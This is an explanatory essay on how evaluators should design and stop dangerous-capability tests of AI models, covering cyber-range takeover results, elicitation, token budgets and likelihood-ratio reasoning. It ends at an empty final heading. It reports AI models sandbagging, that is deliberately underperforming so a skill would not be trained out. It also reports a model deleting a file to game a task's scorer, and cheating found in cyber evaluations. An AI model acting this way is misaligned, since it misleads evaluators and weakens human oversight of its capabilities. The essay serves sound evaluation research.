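# Stopping Rules for Dangerous Capability Tests of AI Models: What Successes and Failures Prove

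## What dangerous capability tests decide, and why success and failure count differently

Evaluators run a dangerous capability test to find out whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. They give the model tasks that require the ability, try hard to get it to succeed, and record what happens. They look for skill at hacking, psychological manipulation and AI research, for chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, and for autonomy, which raises the risk that people lose control of a system. This list comes from *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries.

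Developers test their own models, usually before release, and outside organisations test them too. OpenAI's outside testers include the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, and Irregular, a security company.

Test results affect whether a developer releases a model, what safeguards it adds and how tightly it guards the model against theft. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal. After strong results in early tests of its forthcoming Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it scaled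 up its security controls and the testing of its safeguards. It later placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the company released the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. If the tests had missed the ability, the case for those measures would have been much weaker. A false absence is the mistaken conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

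Tests of hacking ability often take place on a cyber range, which is a simulated network. The model receives a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it on its own over many steps, as AISI explains. The running example here is a test of whether a model can take over a simulated company network. A run is one attempt at the task, from a fresh start to its end. A success rate of 5% or more per run counts as dangerous, so the danger threshold, p0, is 5%. A rate of 0.5% counts as acceptable.

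### How evaluators draw out a capability

A model's first answer to a plain request is a poor guide to what it can do. Evaluators therefore put much of their effort into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools, added computation or further training.

Scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, can have a very large effect on test results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes tests of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. At first the model exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflow flaws (errors that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it). A later project, Naptime, gave the same model new scaffolding, and it then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single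 attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The 5% result reflected the original scaffolding and greatly understated what the model could do.

AISI found that raising the cap on computation also changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents can solve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome of red-teaming (deliberate probing for weaknesses) can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Evaluators may remove the protections that would stop an ordinary user. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results describe the models' underlying ability, not the behaviour of the public product.

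If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and bases each one on the earlier replies, those prompts form a single campaign. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts a campaign as one trial because its attempts are not independent. A second trial must start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Evaluators who count every prompt in a campaign as a trial will greatly overstate how much testing they have done.

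All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well. In some experiments, models have sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on a test. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a section of an AI safety textbook, describes a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 did worse on arithmetic on purpose when they believed that a high score would lead developers to train the skill out of them. The researchers had given the models this information, so the study shows that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

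### Why one success can outweigh many failures

A dangerous capability test can prove that some way of using a model succeeds at a task, and one success is enough to prove it. The opposite claim, that no way of using the model succeeds, covers every prompt, tool, amount of computation and method of further training, including methods that nobody has yet invented. One success disproves this claim, but a list of failed methods, however long, can't prove it unless the list includes every possible method.

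This pattern is familiar from Karl Popper's *Logik der Forschung* (1935), published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Popper held that observation can decide strictly existential and strictly universal statements in only one direction. It can verify that something exists and refute a universal law, but it cannot establish that something exists nowhere, because "we cannot search the whole world" (quoted on Quotewise). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in a particular place does not establish that there are none elsewhere.

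Software tests have the same limitation. In August 1969, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal a program's bugs but can never show that it has none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. He proposed proving a program correct from its text instead. Evaluators of AI models cannot do the same, because nobody can currently prove from a large model's weights that it is unable to take over a network.

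Barnett and Thiergart apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. A success shows that the model can do at least this much, but evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its full capability. New scaffolding or further training might turn a failure into a success, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

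AISI words its findings as lower bounds. In April 2026 it published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates the takeover of a company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that these would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs, which no earlier model had done. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access to them. The seven failed runs don't weaken that conclusion, but they do matter for estimating how reliably the model succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* similarly reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one set "at least once".

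However, a lower bound holds only for the conditions of the test. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in none. But a setup error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, and no security team was watching. The successes therefore prove that the Astra models can take over an unwatched network of this kind from a partial foothold, but not that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

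### When failures count as evidence

In practice the contrast is less sharp, partly because a reported success may be wrong. The scoring program may have a fault, or the model may have reached the goal by a trick unrelated to the ability under test. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A positive result therefore means at least one success that evaluators have checked and found real.

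Evaluators can also try to establish a narrower claim. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception to Dijkstra's rule, which is that a tester can try every input to a function if the set of inputs is finite. No one can try every prompt, but Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the concern is human misuse, only the methods attackers could find matter. If evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses and still find none, there is reason to expect attackers to fail too. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this condition. They also point out that evaluators lose most of their advantage once the model's weights leak, and that the argument does not apply to a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities its testers never discovered.

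Even where a failure proves nothing, it may still shift the odds. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is how many times more probable a result is if the model has the capability than if it does not:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if capable) ÷ P(result, if not capable)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model has the capability, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it does not, and a ratio of exactly 1 is evidence for neither. Multiplying the odds that the model was capable, as judged before the test, by this ratio gives the updated odds. When a test concerns a success rate, as in the network example, "capable" means that the model's rate is at the dangerous level, and "not capable" means that it is at the acceptable level, which need not be zero.

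Kaur gives an example in which failure is strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Suppose that a skilled campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failure then has a 10% chance if the model is dangerous and a 90% chance if it is acceptable, which gives a likelihood ratio of one ninth. An evaluator who began at even odds should lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 10% after one failure, and to about 1% if a second, independent campaign also fails.

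Kaur chose these numbers to illustrate the calculation, not from measurements of a real procedure. Small changes to them affect how much a failure proves. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or two thirds, and the probability of danger falls only from 50% to 40%. A single failed run in the network example is even weaker evidence. A model at the danger threshold fails 95% of its runs and an acceptable one fails 99.5%, so the ratio is about 0.95 and the probability of danger falls from 50% to about 49%. But evidence from repeated failures can accumulate, and at some success rates a long unbroken series of failures outweighs a single success.

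Even so, a model that would succeed only under some rare and unknown method will fail an ordinary test almost as often as a model that could never succeed, so the ratio stays close to 1. Kaur therefore agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that a failed test does little to show that a model would fail under every elicitation method. They disagree about narrower claims. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that a capability is missing. Kaur argues that it can be, provided the evaluators know how well their procedure distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones.

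Part of that knowledge has to come from a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. Evaluators measure how often their procedure finds the capability in that model. If it does so in nine campaigns out of ten, that result supports the 90% in the example. The 10% needs a separate estimate from models known to be acceptable, which Kaur considers harder to get. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but that almost none report the resulting rate. The Zero Energy results are a rough substitute for a positive control. The Astra models solved the range, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures cannot be explained by the range being unsolvable. AISI still notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes) or different prompting. Sandbagging is a further difficulty. If the control model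 does its best and the tested model does not, the measured rate will overstate how reliably the procedure finds the capability in the tested model.

### Four ways a test can end

How much evaluators can learn from a failure also depends on why the attempts stopped. A run can end because the model succeeded, which gives evaluators a positive result once they have checked it. They may still continue testing to learn how often the model succeeds. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy 12 times, and it succeeded every time.

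A test can also end when evaluators have used up the declared budget, which is the attempts, tokens, staff time and methods they commit in advance to use before reporting a negative result. If they have found no real success by then, the result is negative, but only for a budget of that size. In the Mythos Preview tests, AISI allowed 100 million tokens on its ranges. The model was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expected further gains with more tokens.

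Sometimes the model gives up with much of its allowance unused, either announcing that the task is impossible or just stopping work. The cause may be inability, a badly chosen prompt, a refusal or sandbagging, and evaluators cannot tell which from the bare record of a failed run. A failure is also hard to interpret when the model keeps going but gets stuck. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI concluded that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version of Mythos later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, though this does not prove that the older version could have done it. After a model gives up, evaluators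 can continue the test with new runs until the declared budget is spent.

Finally, the evaluator may stop early because of a deadline, the cost, a technical fault or a feeling that further attempts are pointless. If there has been no real success and part of the budget is unused, the result is inconclusive. On Zero Energy, an infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, and AISI reported success in the 11 that finished, without counting the interrupted run as a failure. Other cases are harder to classify. When the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. Whether such a test used its full budget or stopped early depends on its stopping rule, a statement made before testing of the conditions for ending it. If the evaluators never wrote one down, an outsider cannot tell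 which happened.

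## Stating the claim and choosing tasks that can settle it

Evaluators cannot write a stopping rule until they have decided exactly what the test should settle. "The model can take over a company network" has at least three meanings, and each needs a different amount of testing. The possibility claim is that the model can do it at least once under the test conditions. The rate claim is that the model's success rate per run is at least p0, which is 5% in the network example. The attacker claim is that an attacker with a given amount of money, time and skill would probably succeed with the model's help.

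Evidence can prove the possibility claim even when the rate claim is false. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws it had found there into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Both models can write a Firefox exploit, so reporting only the possibility claim would hide the difference between them.

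Irregular reports both kinds of result for GPT-6 Astra. The model solved 20 challenges at least once, and each supports a possibility claim. On CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attack scenarios, Irregular gives an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That average could mean that the model succeeds 59% of the time on every scenario, or that it always solves 59% of the scenarios and never solves the rest, a difference that would matter to an attacker with one particular target.

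Testing of the possibility claim can stop at the first success that evaluators have checked. Testing the rate claim requires counting both successes and failures. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and a model with a 5% success rate would do that well only about 1% of the time, so ten runs were enough to show that Mythos Preview's success rate on that range was very probably above 5%.

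A single success is weaker evidence about the rate, and what it shows depends on how many runs the evaluators made. In a one-run test, a success is ten times as probable at a 5% rate as at 0.5%. In a 100-run test, exactly one success is about ten times as probable at 0.5% as at 5%, because a model at the danger threshold should have succeeded about five times. Kaur points out the same reversal for benchmarks of harmful outputs. In the network example, it happens at 51 runs. In a test at least that long, a single success proves that the model can take over the network, but it is also evidence that the model's rate is at the acceptable level.

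No test can settle the attacker claim on its own, because the claim also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make and how closely the test resembles the real target.

### Deriving the danger threshold from the attacker's attempts

If a run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n, so:

P(at least one success in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

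An attacker who can afford 14 runs has about a 51% chance of success at a 5% rate and a 7% chance at 0.5%. Evaluators can also work backwards. If s is the chance of success at which they would call the model dangerous, the threshold is:

p0 = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n)

If s is 50% and n is 14, p0 is 4.8%, close to the 5% in the network example. The threshold falls quickly as the attacker's resources grow.

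| Attacker's runs | Chance of success at 0.1% per run | At 0.5% per run | At 5% per run | p0 for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 7% | 51% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

A success rate of 0.5% is acceptable only if attackers can make few attempts. Even if a model succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

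A thousand runs can be affordable. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so an attacker has to budget for the whole search. Taking over a network is a bigger job than finding a flaw, so the price per run will differ. Evaluators should estimate n from the cost of a run on their own task, which depends partly on how many tokens each run may use.

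They must also decide whose attempts to count. If the worry is that any one of a hundred attackers might succeed, and each attacker has 14 runs, the number to use is 1,400.

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that the runs are independent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a version that lets the probability vary from one query to the next:

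P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

Suppose an attacker tries 14 methods, 13 with a 1% chance of working and one with a 57% chance. The average is 5%, but the chance of at least one success is 62%, compared with 51% if every method had a 5% chance. The chance falls if attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If half of all networks are immune to the model and it has a 10% success rate on the others, the average is again 5%, but 14 runs against one randomly chosen network have only a 39% chance of producing a success. Tests on a single range cannot reveal this variation between networks. Defenders who notice a failed attack may also stop the attacker from making further attempts.

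Attackers will often make more attempts than evaluators can. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the risk from those extra attempts. They measure the probability that each test query produces a harmful output, including queries whose usual answer is harmless. They take the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate how the maximum grows with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Those forecasts covered requests for chemical and biological instructions from simulated attackers who did not adapt to the replies. A network takeover takes many steps, and measuring a tiny success probability for it would require far more resources.

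In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set a qualitative limit on risk for their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. They argue that nobody can yet evaluate quantitative risk thresholds reliably, and that linking test scores to such a threshold would suggest a rigour that does not exist.

This objection is stronger against the attacker claim, which requires a step from a simulated network to real ones, than against p0 as a threshold for performance on a specified test. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend such capability thresholds over risk thresholds because experts can more easily agree on whether a model has crossed them. In their worked example, a model crosses the threshold if 10% of the time it can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage. They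 want experts to argue about the threshold during test design, not after the results arrive.

### Choosing what counts as one trial

The number of trials, n, has no meaning until evaluators define a trial. For a fixed list of questions, a trial is naturally one prompt. In the network example, it is one run, because p0 is a rate per run and each run starts fresh. When an expert adapts each probe to the model's last reply, a trial is the whole campaign.

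The probes in a campaign tend to fail together. If the expert starts with a mistaken idea about how to get past the model's defences, the next 99 probes may repeat the mistake, and their failures will add little to the evidence from the first. If an evaluator treats 100 failed probes as 100 failed runs in the network example, the likelihood ratio is about 1/100, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 1%. But if the probes really form one campaign, with Kaur's illustrative success rates of 90% and 10%, the ratio is 1/9 and the probability falls only to 10%.

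Prompts on a fixed list can also be partly dependent, for instance when evaluators write many of them from the same template. Kaur applies a standard approximate correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones.

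Kaur also cites a published result whose unit is unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts about half of the responses were affected. We can use these figures to estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not how often a response is harmful, which is what matters to users.

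The unit must also match the way an attacker would work. A real attacker would probably apply the lessons of a failed run to the next one, making the runs a single campaign, so independent runs may understate the danger. Evaluators who want to test this kind of attack should run whole campaigns and set the threshold per campaign. An attacker who can run two independent campaigns has an even chance of at least one success when each succeeds 29% of the time, so p0 would be 29%.

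### Tasks that rule danger out and tasks that rule it in

Evaluators often cannot test the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks, which stand in for it. The choice of task affects whether a success or a failure is more informative.

Righetti (2024), in *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, illustrates this with biological weapons. On a test of specialist knowledge, models did as well as biology PhD students who had an hour per question and could look up anything. That result did not show that a model could teach an untrained person to make a weapon, which also takes practical laboratory skill. On a harder test, in which models had to work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, they did much worse than PhD researchers, which could give a developer some reassurance. Failure on an easy test suggests that a model is safe, but success leaves the question open, a pattern Righetti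 calls "one-directionality".

Likelihood ratios explain the pattern. Suppose a model must move from one machine to another to take over a network, and that 98% of dangerous models and 60% of acceptable models pass a test of this step. A failure then has a likelihood ratio, of dangerous to acceptable models, of 0.02 ÷ 0.40, or 1/20, which is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. A success has a ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, which is hardly evidence at all. The pattern is reversed for one run of the full takeover. At the rates in the network example, a success has a ratio of 10 and a failure has a ratio of 0.95.

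A model can do well on tests of separate skills and still usually fail to complete a whole attack. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles that test individual skills. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and most of its runs fell short of a full takeover. Small failure rates add up over a long series of steps. If a model had a 96% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it would finish all of them only 27% of the time.

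Righetti therefore proposes working backwards from a test realistic enough to justify costly action. In the version he describes, people without expertise would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would have $50,000, a simple laboratory and perhaps three months. Half would have help from an AI model and half would have only the internet. A commenter on the essay asks what would follow if both groups did well. The test would then have shown a danger that restricting the model would do little to reduce. Righetti leaves open whether a 5% success rate among participants would justify drastic measures or whether it would take 50%, which is the same choice as setting p0. He wants decision-makers to agree, before testing, on what result would justify action.

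A realistic test of this kind is expensive, so evaluators can begin with a cheaper test of one step the task requires. If the model fails that step despite thorough elicitation, they may not need the realistic test. If the model passes, they have learned little about the danger and should move on to the realistic test.

### Checking that the step is really necessary

Failure on an easier step is reassuring only if a model cannot cause the harm without that step. Clymer and colleagues build this condition into their "inability argument" in *Safety Cases* (2024). Experts first identify how users or the AI system itself could cause unacceptable harm. They then design proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out any of those plans. The developer must show that the model fails these tasks even after further training on them, and that this training reliably brings out the ability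 when a model has it. The experts must also be about as good at devising harmful plans as the people and systems they are worried about.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that an unanticipated route to the harm would undermine this reasoning. As in their argument about failed tests, they think the assumption that the harm requires the skill under test may be defensible for human misuse, but they see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might succeed by other methods. They want regulators to make developers list and defend such assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate.

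Even a modest doubt about whether a step is necessary makes failure at that step much weaker evidence. In the example above, failing the step had a likelihood ratio of 1/20. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would use a route that avoids the step, and that such a model is no better at the step than an acceptable one. The ratio becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/20, or about 1/7. Repeating the test cannot bring the ratio below 1/10, because a dangerous model that avoids the step would keep failing just as an acceptable model does.

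Evaluators can test the assumption that the step is necessary by reading the records of models that completed the full task and checking whether every success included the step. Zero Energy is useful for this because the Astra models had to find attack paths that AISI had not planted, and a proxy based on one expected path might have missed them. Evaluators can also give the proxy to a model known to be capable of the full task. If that model fails the proxy despite good elicitation, the step is probably unnecessary. Neither check covers routes that no model has yet taken.

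Goemans and colleagues reduce the problem by starting with the easiest harmful scenarios. In one, a model helps a technical non-expert match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model cannot do that, they reason, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder scenarios. They apply this reasoning to familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, which evaluators may be unable to foresee, they rely partly on monitoring after release.

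Tasks meant to rule danger in can fail in the opposite way, because a model may pass by an easier route than the intended one. Gekker and colleagues mention a debugging task that scored a model on whether its output matched the contents of a certain file. The model deleted the file, output nothing and received an almost perfect score. They recommend that designers map every output that would pass, to be confident that none is easier to produce than the intended solution.

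### How much evidence is enough

Once evaluators have a claim and a suitable task, they need to decide how far a negative result must lower the odds of danger before a release is reasonable. Kaur derives this standard from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is justified when:

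P(dangerous) × cost of a missed danger ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

Rearranging this shows that the odds of danger must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds, meaning the odds before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The test must therefore achieve:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (L × prior odds)

If a missed danger would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the evaluators start with even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must fall to 0.01, which brings the probability of danger down to about 1%. Without any test result, the rule would favour delay. With the campaigns in Kaur's illustration, each independent failure multiplies the odds by 1/9. Two failed campaigns give a ratio of 1/81, or 0.012, which narrowly misses the standard. A third gives 1/729, or 0.0014, which meets it. With single runs at the rates in the network example, meeting the standard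 would take about 100 failures in a row.

The number of failed campaigns needed also depends on the starting odds. If the evaluators had good reason to put the probability of danger at 90% before the test, the prior odds would be 9 and the ratio would have to fall to 1/900. They would then need four failed campaigns instead of three. If they had started at 10%, two would be enough.

Both inputs are judgements, and people may disagree widely about them. For a catastrophe, L could be far above 100. The calculation also treats release and delay as the only options and considers only two possible success rates, so a model with a 2% rate fits neither hypothesis. It can still show when more testing cannot help. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would avoid the step under test, the likelihood ratio can never fall to 0.01, however many times the model fails. The evaluators would need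 a different task, or evidence that a dangerous model could not avoid this step.

Evaluators should write down L and the prior odds before the first run. Otherwise they could later choose values that make almost any negative result look sufficient.

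## Setting the budget of attempts, tokens and time

In the network example, about 100 failed runs in a row lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 1%, provided each run is long enough for a dangerous model to succeed at its full rate of 5%. If the runs are too short, dangerous and acceptable models will both fail almost every time, and 100 failures will be weak evidence that a model is acceptable. Evaluators therefore have to set the size of each run as well as the number of runs. They can cap a run in tokens, hours, dollars or turns (a turn is one response from the model, usually with one use of a tool). They set these limits for a given elicitation method and decide separately whether to improve the method.

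AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the same sixfold ratio holds in the network example, a model at the danger threshold would succeed in 5% of runs of 50 million tokens but only 0.8% of runs of 2 million. An acceptable model's rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.08%. A hundred failed long runs would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.01, while a hundred failed short runs would have a ratio of 0.47, which lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to 32%. In both cases, the evaluators could truthfully report that they spent their whole budget without a success.

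### How larger budgets change the results

The sixfold ratio is only an illustration, but AISI and Irregular did find that models solve some tasks only when given more than the usual budget. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the tokens added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size took about twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI cautions that the samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

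A small token cap can completely hide a model's ability to do a long task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step network range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 20 million, a thousand runs of Mythos Preview would probably all have failed.

AISI also offers a way to estimate the necessary budget before testing begins. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions and a week of work took billions. The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours, which suggests a budget of at least tens of millions of tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, so evaluators can use it to spot a cap that is far too low but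 not to confirm that a cap is high enough.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) is the broadest study of the question, testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made five runs per task with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five without. The model could submit answers repeatedly, and when its context window filled up, it replaced the older material with a summary. For cybersecurity, the researchers reused earlier AISI data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and from five models on The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million.

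On the five main benchmarks, they measured how much the average score rose between the usual published limit and their own.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
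| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points means one or two more tasks solved per model, and the gain varied widely between models. The SWE-Bench Pro result is also easy to misread because it compares 16 million tokens with 30 million, and the models had already made most of their gains by 16 million. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, performance on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, even a 600-fold increase made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit.

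Hacking fits that description, and all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they reached 50 million tokens. Their scores are therefore lower bounds even for this one method. Newer models also tend to gain more from a large budget than older ones. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take humans 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and on four-hour tasks when it had 50 million. Evaluators who keep the same token cap from year to year may therefore miss more of each new model's ability.

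### Turning a plateau into a stopping rule

If performance has stopped rising, more tokens are unlikely to change the result. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it is still rising when a run reaches its cap:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

The result, g, is how many percentage points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if the recent trend continued. Suppose a model has solved 40% of a set of tasks by 25 million tokens and 43% by 50 million. The last doubling added 3 points, and log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, so g is about 3/0.3, or 10. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak when g is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

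They use this measure to describe their results, but evaluators could turn it into a stopping rule by choosing a starting cap and a maximum in advance. If g is 1 or more at the starting cap, evaluators double the cap and let the unfinished runs continue. They stop when g falls below 1 or when the runs reach the maximum. If g is still above 1 at the maximum, they report the success rate as a lower bound. Under this rule, AISI would have had to go beyond 50 million tokens for every model on the capture-the-flag tasks.

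A cut-off of 1 point suits a benchmark with many tasks better than it suits the network example, where the dangerous and acceptable rates are only 4.5 points apart. A model with an acceptable success rate of 0.5% that gains just under 1 point with each tenfold increase in tokens could reach almost 2.5% if an attacker used a hundred times as many. The measure is also coarse when there are few runs. In a test of 100 runs, a single success during the last doubling puts g at 3.3. With fewer than about 330 runs, one such success puts g over the cut-off, so the rule only checks whether any run succeeded in the second half of its token allowance.

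A more serious problem is that a model with no successes has a g of zero at every cap. On The Last Ones, a curve of completed takeovers would have been flat at 20 million tokens, because no model had succeeded by then. Measuring partial progress, such as how many of the 32 steps the model completed, reduces this problem. If that number is still rising at the cap, the budget was too small, even if no run reached the end. McFadyen and colleagues measured The Last Ones this way and found that three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of a low ability, and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

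The curve may also never flatten, which leaves no plateau score to report, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, points out. METR adds that a model may plan differently if it expects a short run. Its score halfway through a long run can therefore differ from the score it would get if it knew from the start that it had half the tokens. METR therefore recommends telling agents their budget and how evaluators will score them.

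### One long run or many short ones

Evaluators can spend the same number of tokens on one long run or several short ones. To compare the two, McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their data as if they had divided one run's tokens among ten runs and counted a success if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose tasks are short-answer questions, splitting the tokens raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

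Splitting the token budget across several short runs also brought little benefit on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, where the environment keeps a model's earlier changes. Ten short runs overtook one long run only at large token totals, between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for hacking, but a model's earlier changes also persist during a network takeover, so a model that starts afresh loses every password and foothold it has gained.

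Short runs can still provide the same evidence with fewer tokens when a dangerous model sometimes succeeds in them. With the sixfold ratio above, about 610 failed runs of 2 million tokens provide as much evidence as 100 failed runs of 50 million, and they use 1.2 billion tokens instead of 5 billion. Evaluators can rely on that calculation only if they know how often a dangerous model succeeds in a short run, so they would have to test a positive control with both token budgets. If the control never succeeds in short runs, adding more of them will not help.

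### Cost per success

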